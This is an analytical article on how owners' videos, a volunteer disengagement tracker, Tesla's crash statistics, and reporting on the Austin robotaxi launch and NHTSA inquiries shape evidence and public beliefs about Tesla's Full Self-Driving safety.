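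Three people with direct knowledge of the matter said Tesla had built a system to prioritize data from drivers likely to share their experience online. Tesla called these drivers "VIP" users and at times put their data in separate queues. Data annotators prioritized clips from the influencers' routes. Tesla also sent test drivers to places shown in the videos, including Cook's left turn and Lombard Street, a steep street of hairpin bends in San Francisco.

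Musk's own cars got even closer attention. Annotators said they had worked on routes around Tesla, SpaceX and Twitter sites and a mansion he used to own. "It seemed like we were purposely making his car better," one former employee said, adding that it "felt dishonest".

Some workers defended the attention to influencers. These drivers pushed the software to its limits, so their footage was full of the hard cases it needed to learn. Tesla sends the improved software to everyone, so an owner in Ohio might benefit from work on a left turn in Florida. Tesla also worked on local problems that other drivers had. Peterson, a reporter at The Information, wrote that the Autopilot team had noticed Tesla drivers having trouble with FSD in San Francisco's Sunset District.

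The less flattering reading is that the influencers' cars came to perform better on their usual routes than other people's cars did on theirs. Electrek's editor, Fred Lambert, had used FSD Beta for more than two years, and he and his friends had long found that their cars in Quebec and the Northeast did worse than the ones in videos from California. He had suspected that Tesla trained FSD mainly on West Coast roads. His experience fits the Business Insider account, but harder roads and worse weather could also explain it.

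Both readings are probably true to some extent. How much each matters depends on how far labeling one left turn improves the software's handling of others, and Casner's objection is a reason to be cautious about assuming that it helps much. Either way, training the software on a test route undermines the repeat-route method. Cook's turn was a good benchmark in 2021, but after Tesla had sent its own drivers there, a smoother turn might show only that the software had learned that intersection.

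Later reporting makes this kind of route-by-route preparation more believable. Reuters (2026) interviewed nine former annotators and a former Tesla self-driving engineer for *Why Tesla's AI trainers don't trust its self-driving tech - or its safety stats*, published on May 28. Two annotators said staff drove prototypes along the event's route every night for weeks before Tesla unveiled its Cybercab robotaxi in October 2024. Annotators then spent hundreds of hours labeling curbs and road markings in the video. Before the Austin robotaxi launch, Tesla's Utah annotation staff doubled to about 300. One annotator said of the cars trained for Austin's restricted zone, "You can't get creative outside of that."

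But the same interviews support the idea that public videos help other drivers. Four former employees said managers often started projects after news reports or social media posts showed FSD making mistakes. One project followed a video in which light reflecting off a passenger's watch blinded a camera and shut FSD down. Fixing that problem could help any owner.

### What owners log

A better way to use owners' experience is to count all of their drives, including the uneventful ones. The FSD Community Tracker does this with volunteers' reports. It calls a takeover a "disengagement" and classifies it as critical if there was a safety issue, such as a likely accident, a missed red light or driving on the wrong side of the road. Takeovers for being in the wrong lane or for courtesy are non-critical, and a light tap on the accelerator doesn't count as a disengagement.

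Elias Martinez, a former US Marine and one of the earliest beta testers, runs the tracker. Volunteer drivers log problems on the car's screen as they happen, and the top contributors get weekly recognition (Hetzner, 2025, *'Elon is gambling'*). In July 2025, the tracker showed one critical disengagement about every 340 miles for version 13.2.9. By June 2026, it showed one about every 1,950 miles for version 14, according to Roth's blog post *The Tracker Shows a Collapse*, which analyzes data from 387 of the volunteers.

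Roth's analysis also shows that data from a small group of early testers can be misleading. Version 14.1, which only early-access owners had, at first appeared to go 9,300 city miles between critical disengagements. That figure came from a handful of drives and fell sharply as more people logged more miles. Roth concluded that the software had not become worse and that the first figure had never been reliable. To test whether inexperienced newcomers had caused the drop, he excluded anyone with under 50 miles, which changed the share of drives without a disengagement by at most half a percentage point.

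At one critical disengagement per 1,950 miles, a tester who logs 500 miles has a 77 percent chance of recording none. He did not account for this when he noted that 76 percent of the testers' records for version 14 had no critical disengagement and took that as a sign of how reliable the software had become.

The tracker's figures also depend on the mix of roads. Musk had cited the tracker as proof of progress, but Fortune (2025) found that on city streets alone, the distance between critical interventions had risen only from 21 miles to 40. The volunteers are also not a random sample, and each decides what counts as a safety issue. Electrek fairly called the data "far from perfect" but the best available. Still, the change from 340 miles to 1,950 is too large to dismiss and is much better evidence of improvement than any single video.

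### Tesla's figures and the annotators' accounts

Tesla has far more data than the volunteers. In February 2026 it reported 830 major collisions over roughly 4.4 billion miles on FSD in the US and Canada, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*. That is one per 5.3 million miles, about eight times the distance Tesla gives for the average US driver. The sample is large enough, but the comparison with the average driver is a problem.

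Reuters asked 11 traffic-safety researchers to review Tesla's method, and 10 called the result misleading marketing. They and the reporters found several faults:

- Tesla counted its own crashes only if airbags deployed, but compared them with US crashes in which a vehicle needed towing. This inflated its claimed advantage about threefold.
- The average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average US vehicle 12.8, so most of the cars in the comparison lack recent safety features.
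- Tesla counts a crash if FSD was on within the previous five seconds. Federal reporting rules use 30 seconds.
- Drivers choose when to use FSD, and they use it mostly on highways, where crashes are rarer per mile.

Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician, redid an earlier Tesla comparison using only airbag crashes. He found that Teslas on FSD or Autopilot went about three times as far between crashes as the average car, but warned that remaining flaws in the comparison meant this did not show FSD was three times safer. Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, called Tesla's report "marketing puffery". Tesla acknowledges that its assumptions, including those about crashes not reported to the police, could skew the US average in either direction. It also publishes a comparison with manually driven Teslas, which reduces the problem of vehicle age. But every figure for FSD (Supervised)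 describes the software together with a human who can correct it, so none measures how safely the software would drive alone.

Federal crash reports don't show how safe FSD is either. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, counted 236 crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance in July 2026, four of them fatal. Motorhead (2026), a newsletter critical of Tesla, reported in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* that airbags deployed in 414 non-highway crashes from January to September, up 186 percent on the year before. These counts are troubling, but they include Autopilot crashes, and owners were also driving more city miles on FSD. In a June 2026 letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026), two senators complained that NHTSA doesn't require carmakers to report the miles driven. They also noted that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that reports it to Tesla.

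The former annotators who spoke to Reuters had watched footage that few outsiders could see, and they described cars that failed to brake on freeway exits and near misses with children. Seven of the nine said they wouldn't trust FSD to drive them. The reporters did not see the footage, and the annotators watched only the clips that managers assigned to them, which probably contained more failures than a random sample would. Their accounts are therefore good evidence that these failures happened, but they show little about how often.

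Two large screens in the Utah office showed how often drivers had to intervene, a figure Musk has refused to share. One former employee said the miles between interventions "would go up and down like the stock market", with no consistent improvement.

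## How have the videos shaped beliefs about FSD's safety?

In August 2022, Dan O'Dowd launched a television ad campaign showing Teslas running over child-sized mannequins. O'Dowd owns Green Hills Software, which supplies the car industry, and is behind the Dawn Project, which campaigns against unsafe software in safety-critical systems. He wanted NHTSA to ban FSD until Musk proved that it wouldn't "mow down children". Tesla's admirers responded with their own videos.

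### Mannequins and children

The two sides first disagreed about whether FSD had been on. Electrek wrote that it was "never engaged", reasoning that FSD needs map data to start and that O'Dowd had used a closed course. The Dawn Project sent Electrek a sworn statement that FSD had been activated "in the manner instructed by the owner's manual". Electrek was inferring from how the software is supposed to work, while the statement was direct testimony, though from the people who made the advertisement. Data from the car would have been better evidence than either.

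If FSD was on, the footage shows that the software could hit a child-sized object on that course when nobody intervened, but not how often it would hit a real child on a street. The Dawn Project also claimed that millions of people would die every day if FSD drove unsupervised, but closed-course tests with mannequins can't establish that.

Omar Qazi of Whole Mars Catalog and Tad Park, a fund manager, then filmed tests with real children. Park told CNBC that the children were never in danger and that he was ready to take over. YouTube removed both videos after CNBC asked about them, because its rules prohibit showing "a minor participating in dangerous activities". Teslarati's *Videos disproving false Tesla FSD Beta claims removed by YouTube*, whose writer disclosed that she owned Tesla stock, objected that YouTube leaves more dangerous videos online.

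The tests disproved very little, despite that headline. Software can stop for a child on one road and still hit a mannequin on another. Software that fails about a quarter of the time could still pass ten runs in a row, and it would take about 3,000 clean runs to show a failure rate below one in 1,000. Qazi told Teslarati that FSD Beta "has no problem detecting pedestrians of all ages". He added that pedestrians were at no risk even if the software missed them, as long as the driver paid attention, but a test of whether the car stops by itself can't support that claim about the driver.

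Tesla's deputy general counsel, Dinna Eskin, sent O'Dowd a cease-and-desist letter on August 11. She wrote that his tests "misuse and misrepresent" the technology, and she defended Tesla's safety claims partly by citing "experiences shared by our customers". O'Dowd refused to take down the video, which had about a million views by late August. Hetzner thought that customers' accounts also needed to be treated with caution, because Musk rebuked one of them, James Locke, for criticizing version 10.69 less than two weeks after Eskin's letter.

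### The robotaxi launch

Tesla again relied on friendly witnesses when it opened its robotaxi service in Austin on June 22, 2025. Most of the first riders were influencers who had traveled to Texas for the launch, according to *Tesla robotaxi finally launches but hiccups include long wait times* (Hetzner, 2025). A Tesla employee sat in the front passenger seat of every car as a safety monitor. Tesla published no figures for the day, but Ashok Elluswamy, the head of the program, posted a photo of the command center with a screen showing 112 rides and 499 miles.

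The reviews were very favorable. Dan Ives, a Wedbush analyst who was already advising clients to buy Tesla stock, told them that the cars "exceeded our expectations". But 499 miles is a small sample. Even if every mile had been faultless, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as one every 166 miles, based on the rule of three at 95% confidence.

The riders' own videos showed the cars making mistakes. Rob Maurer, a former Tesla podcaster, was in the back seat when his car started a left turn, swerved back and ended up in a lane for oncoming traffic. The driver behind honked. Maurer said on camera that they were on the wrong side of the double yellow lines, but that this wasn't a safety issue because no vehicles were in sight.

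NHTSA contacted Tesla the next day, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025). The agency had reviewed videos of one robotaxi apparently using the wrong lane and another speeding, according to Insurance Journal (2025). On July 1 its defects office wrote to Tesla to ask about the size of the fleet, among other things. Tesla answered in meetings at the end of the month and requested confidentiality, so there is no public version of its reply, according to Bloomberg Law's *NHTSA Staff Sought Ride in Tesla Robotaxis in Austin Last Month* (2025).

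Journalists couldn't easily check the service for themselves because they needed an invitation. One influencer boasted that he had ignored a Reuters reporter's approaches. Even so, InsideEVs' *'Tesla Knows How To Use Them'* calls the number of influencers who pointed out problems surprising.

The commentary was often more favorable than the footage. In July, Joe Tegtmeyer filmed a ride during which the safety monitor had to stop the car at a railroad crossing as a train approached. According to Hetzner, he reported this openly but called the ride "almost perfect" and argued that Tesla should add more cars. Viewers could have come away with opposite beliefs depending on whether they focused on the failure or on his verdict.

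A year after the launch, a Bloomberg reporter tried the service repeatedly and found many of the inconveniences that the first riders had described (*Tesla’s Robotaxi Falls Short With Long Waits and Stalled Rides*, Insurance Journal, 2026). The table compares the reporter's account with the first day.

| | First riders, June 2025 | Bloomberg, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Unusually long waits for some | Up to 30 minutes, and periods with no booking at all |
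| Pickup and drop-off | One rider walked a quarter of a mile to his car | Cars stopped across the street, several buildings away or in an alley |
| Safety monitor | On every ride | On 3 of 10 rides |
| Fleet | About a dozen cars | 59 cars in three Texas cities |

Reuters' *Tesla's robotaxi rollout features Texas-sized wait times* (2026) describes similar trouble in Dallas and Houston. So the influencers were fairly reliable about what a ride was like, but the forecasts held up much worse. In July 2025, Musk predicted that autonomous ride-hailing would probably reach half the US population by the end of the year, and pleasant trips around south Austin could not have shown whether that was realistic.

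Musk says "convenience issues" are holding the cars back, because software built for maximum safety gets "paranoid" and stuck. Legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith thinks these problems probably mean the technology isn't ready, and that the Texas service is mostly a showcase for publicity or investors. But Tesla has removed the monitor from most rides, which is real progress that Smith's reading doesn't account for. Tesla had reported 17 incidents to NHTSA since the launch, including two low-speed crashes that remote employees caused. Without the fleet's mileage, that number doesn't show whether the cars are safer than human drivers.

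### What regulators did with the footage

Experts and officials were using owners' videos as evidence years before the robotaxi launch. In 2021, Selika Josiah Talbott, an American University professor who studies autonomous vehicles, told Consumer Reports that the cars in the videos she had seen drove "almost like a drunk driver". She thought the right turns were fairly solid but the left turns were "almost wild".

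On January 5, 2022, California's DMV told Tesla that it was reconsidering its decision to treat FSD Beta as driver assistance. It cited recent software updates, "videos showing dangerous use of that technology", NHTSA's open investigations and the opinions of other experts, according to Claims Journal's *California DMV Reviewing Approach to Regulating Tesla’s Public Self-Driving Test* (2022). NDTV reported that online clips at the time showed drivers grabbing the wheel to keep the car from hitting a pole or veering into the oncoming lane.

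This is the clearest case of testers' footage influencing a regulator. The DMV had accepted Tesla's classification, and the videos helped persuade it to reconsider it. But they were only one of four reasons, and the DMV did not say how much weight it gave them.

Owners' posts also drew attention to a fault at railroad crossings. By September 2025, dozens of owners had described near misses in which they said FSD had failed to detect flashing lights, signs or lowered barriers. *Tesla self-driving function fails at some railroad crossings, drivers warn* (Baio, 2025) drew on forum posts and interviews. Many similar reports from unconnected drivers are much better evidence of a recurring fault than one viral clip.

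### Tesla's reposts

NHTSA also worried about what people were learning from the favorable videos. In April 2024, Tesla gave US owners a free trial of FSD, and NHTSA asked for a briefing. Tesla told the agency that its manual, the car's screen and a YouTube video all made clear that drivers must stay vigilant. Meanwhile, Tesla's X account was reposting owners who appeared not to be vigilant.

On May 14, Gregory Magno, a division chief in NHTSA's defects office, emailed Tesla about seven of these reposts. The agency later published the email as an attachment to NHTSA (2024), its request for information in a defect investigation.

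| Tesla's repost | What the owner showed or described | Views |
|---|---|---|
| April 1 | No hands on the wheel in a parking lot with several pedestrians | 87,300 |
| April 4 | No hands on the wheel during a U-turn at a dead end | 76,600 |
| April 11 | A 13-mile trip to the emergency room during a heart attack | 1.6 million |
| April 18 | How FSD could help aging drivers to keep driving | 830,000 |
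| April 26 | A driver who didn't see why the car was waiting at a green light until another vehicle sped past | 16 million |
| May 6 | A 50-minute drive after a sporting event, which commenters said could help drinkers | 4.8 million |
| May 7 | Hands mostly off the wheel, and praise for sitting back while the car drives | 50.3 million |

Magno wrote that the posts might encourage people to see FSD as a chauffeur or "Robotaxi" even though it needed constant attention. He called them "lost opportunities to temper enthusiasm" and asked Tesla to revisit its communications. He also objected to a video on Tesla's website that showed a driver with his hands on his knees and opened with the statement that he was "only there for legal reasons".

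The seven posts had about 74 million views in total, while the YouTube video that Tesla cited in its briefing had 212,500. The ratio of about 350 to 1 is very rough, because X and YouTube count views differently and many people probably saw several of the posts. Still, the unguarded message in the posts clearly reached far more people than the careful message in the video.

In the April 26 video, the car apparently waited for a vehicle that the driver hadn't noticed, as a good safety system should. But the clip also shows a driver who wasn't watching the junction, and it could teach viewers that they don't need to watch.

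NHTSA opened its investigation that October, after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. It wrote that the drivers might not have fully understood what the system could do or known that they were responsible for deciding where to use it. It also asked Tesla how the car's warnings manage the confidence the system conveys, and referred to Magno's email and two more of Tesla's X posts. NHTSA therefore treated Tesla's social media as relevant to a safety defect, but it didn't claim that any of the four drivers had seen the posts. Tesla did not respond when reporters asked about the email (Krisher, *US agency says Tesla's public statements imply that its vehicles can drive*, 2024; Bloomberg, *Tesla Was Told to Temper Robotaxi Fervor Months Before US Probe*, 2024).

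### Drivers who film themselves not watching

People were filming misuse of Tesla's driver assistance by 2021. AFP's *‘Idiots will be idiots’* (2021) opens with a TikTok video of a drunken joyride in which the Tesla served as "designated driver". *Tesla owners are now filming themselves breaking the law on FSD* (Lambert, 2026) reports that such clips had become a genre on Instagram, TikTok and X by August 2026. Owners filmed themselves apparently asleep, playing video games, watching live television or typing on a laptop while FSD drove.

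Lambert called the supply of clips endless, but nobody has counted them or compared their number with the number of FSD drivers. Some may be staged, since a man slumped in his seat could be pretending, but even a staged clip could persuade a viewer to do it for real. The clips are good evidence that some owners think this behavior is worth showing off, but they reveal little about how many owners behave this way off camera.

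In September 2026, Musk shared a clip of Larry, a 98-year-old from Farmington, New Mexico, who uses FSD to get around town. Larry told the car channel The Fast Lane, "I don't want to look at every intersection," and said he trusted the car "100%". Sawyer Merritt had posted the clip, and Musk added a heart emoji when he shared it. It passed nine million views, according to Lambert (2026), in *Musk promotes blatant Tesla FSD misuse as crash lawyers rejoice*.

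Larry wasn't asleep, and he may well be safer with FSD than without it. He also knew he was gambling: "I take a chance that it won't, but the odds are good." But Tesla's terms require active supervision, and he was describing the opposite. Magno had complained about a similar message aimed at aging drivers more than two years earlier. When Tesla's chief executive shares such a clip approvingly, viewers have reason to think the company doesn't take its own warning seriously.

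### What studies of drivers found

The most detailed research on early users has reassuring findings about FSD Beta but raises concerns about what might follow it. For *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta* (2023), Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues interviewed 103 Tesla drivers between February and June 2022. Of these, 82% had FSD Beta and the rest had only Autopilot. Their average age was 43, and 91% were men.

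Forty-six of the 103 participants described becoming complacent with Autopilot, for example by taking their eyes off the road. The researchers found no such pattern for FSD Beta. Twenty-five participants said it increased their workload, and 19 said it made driving more stressful. One had counted 43 disengagements on an 11-mile round trip. Another compared using it to having a 12-year-old on his lap.

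One participant had seen a video of a Canadian tester with his hands in his lap. "Clearly, he hasn't experienced the things that I've experienced," the participant said of the tester. His own experience driving with the software mattered more to him than the video. CleanTechnica's *Why Do Tesla Fans Say They Don’t Experience Drowsiness & Distraction On Autopilot?* (2021) similarly argued that videos might make people think the system was close to a robotaxi, but that anyone who had used it knew better.

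These findings are limited partly because the researchers recruited participants through online Tesla communities and warned that these drivers were more enthusiastic than the general population. They are also limited because the drivers were describing software that failed constantly. The drivers' complacency with Autopilot fits NASA researcher Steve Casner's warning that trust makes such systems dangerous. Lambert's 2026 clips suggest that drivers may now be growing complacent with FSD too, but the clips aren't proof.

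Owning a Tesla doesn't guarantee that a driver understands automation. In a survey covered by Streetsblog (2021), 37% of drivers correctly understood what an autonomous car can and can't do, compared with 32% of Tesla owners. Salehi (2025) reported from interviews that most Tesla drivers had an accurate early understanding of the system, with gaps about Autopilot's limits in city driving. Montgomery, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2025) surveyed 1,260 owners of Tesla, GM, Ford and Nissan vehicles about how the driver and the system share the steering, but didn't ask whether owners trust FSD.

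Two other studies show that information from outside the car can change how people think about it. The AAA Foundation's *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (2020) concluded that subtle differences in what consumers are told can strongly affect their expectations. In two laboratory experiments, Mamun and Mueller's *The Use of Social Forums to Train Users About Shortcomings of Tesla* (2023) found that people who had seen material from owners' forums were better at anticipating and recognizing hazards in simulated drives.

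None of these studies separates the effect of owners' videos from the effects of Tesla's marketing or news of crashes. Mamun and Mueller come closest, but they used explanations of FSD's shortcomings, which teach something very different from a video of a drive without interventions. Researchers could show some people videos of drives without interventions and others videos of failures, then compare how closely the two groups watch the road in a simulator.

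### Caution or overtrust?

Supporters can make a good case that the videos taught people the system's limits. Testers showed the swerve under the monorail, the wild left turns and the robotaxi in the wrong lane, and regulators acted on some of the footage. Mamun and Mueller, whose experiments suggest that owners can be good teachers, also point out that a vendor has an interest in hiding its product's limitations.

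Critics respond that most people see the praise and not the failures. Fortune (2023) reported that Missy Cummings, an engineer who has advised NHTSA, blamed carmakers for marketing systems like FSD as hands-free and called this "a nightmare". Her criticism was of marketing, but Tesla made owners' videos part of its marketing by reposting them. Ed Niedermeyer, an author and Tesla critic, said of the robotaxi influencers that "they know what their job is".

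Both sides are probably right about different years. In 2021 and 2022 the software failed so often that almost any unedited drive showed viewers why drivers had to be careful. In June 2026, volunteers recorded one critical disengagement per 1,950 miles. At that rate, someone who watched a hundred unselected ten-mile drives would have about a 60% chance of seeing no critical disengagements, and could conclude that nobody needs to watch the road even if every tester was honest.

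The critics are also right that videos are a poor substitute for data. Elias Martinez, who runs the volunteers' tracker, told Hetzner that Tesla should publish its figures because it is "driving on public roads". At the time, Tesla was asking federal regulators to keep its robotaxi safety record confidential. Even after almost a year of filmed rides, the public didn't know how many robotaxis Tesla had until new regulations made the number public in May 2026.
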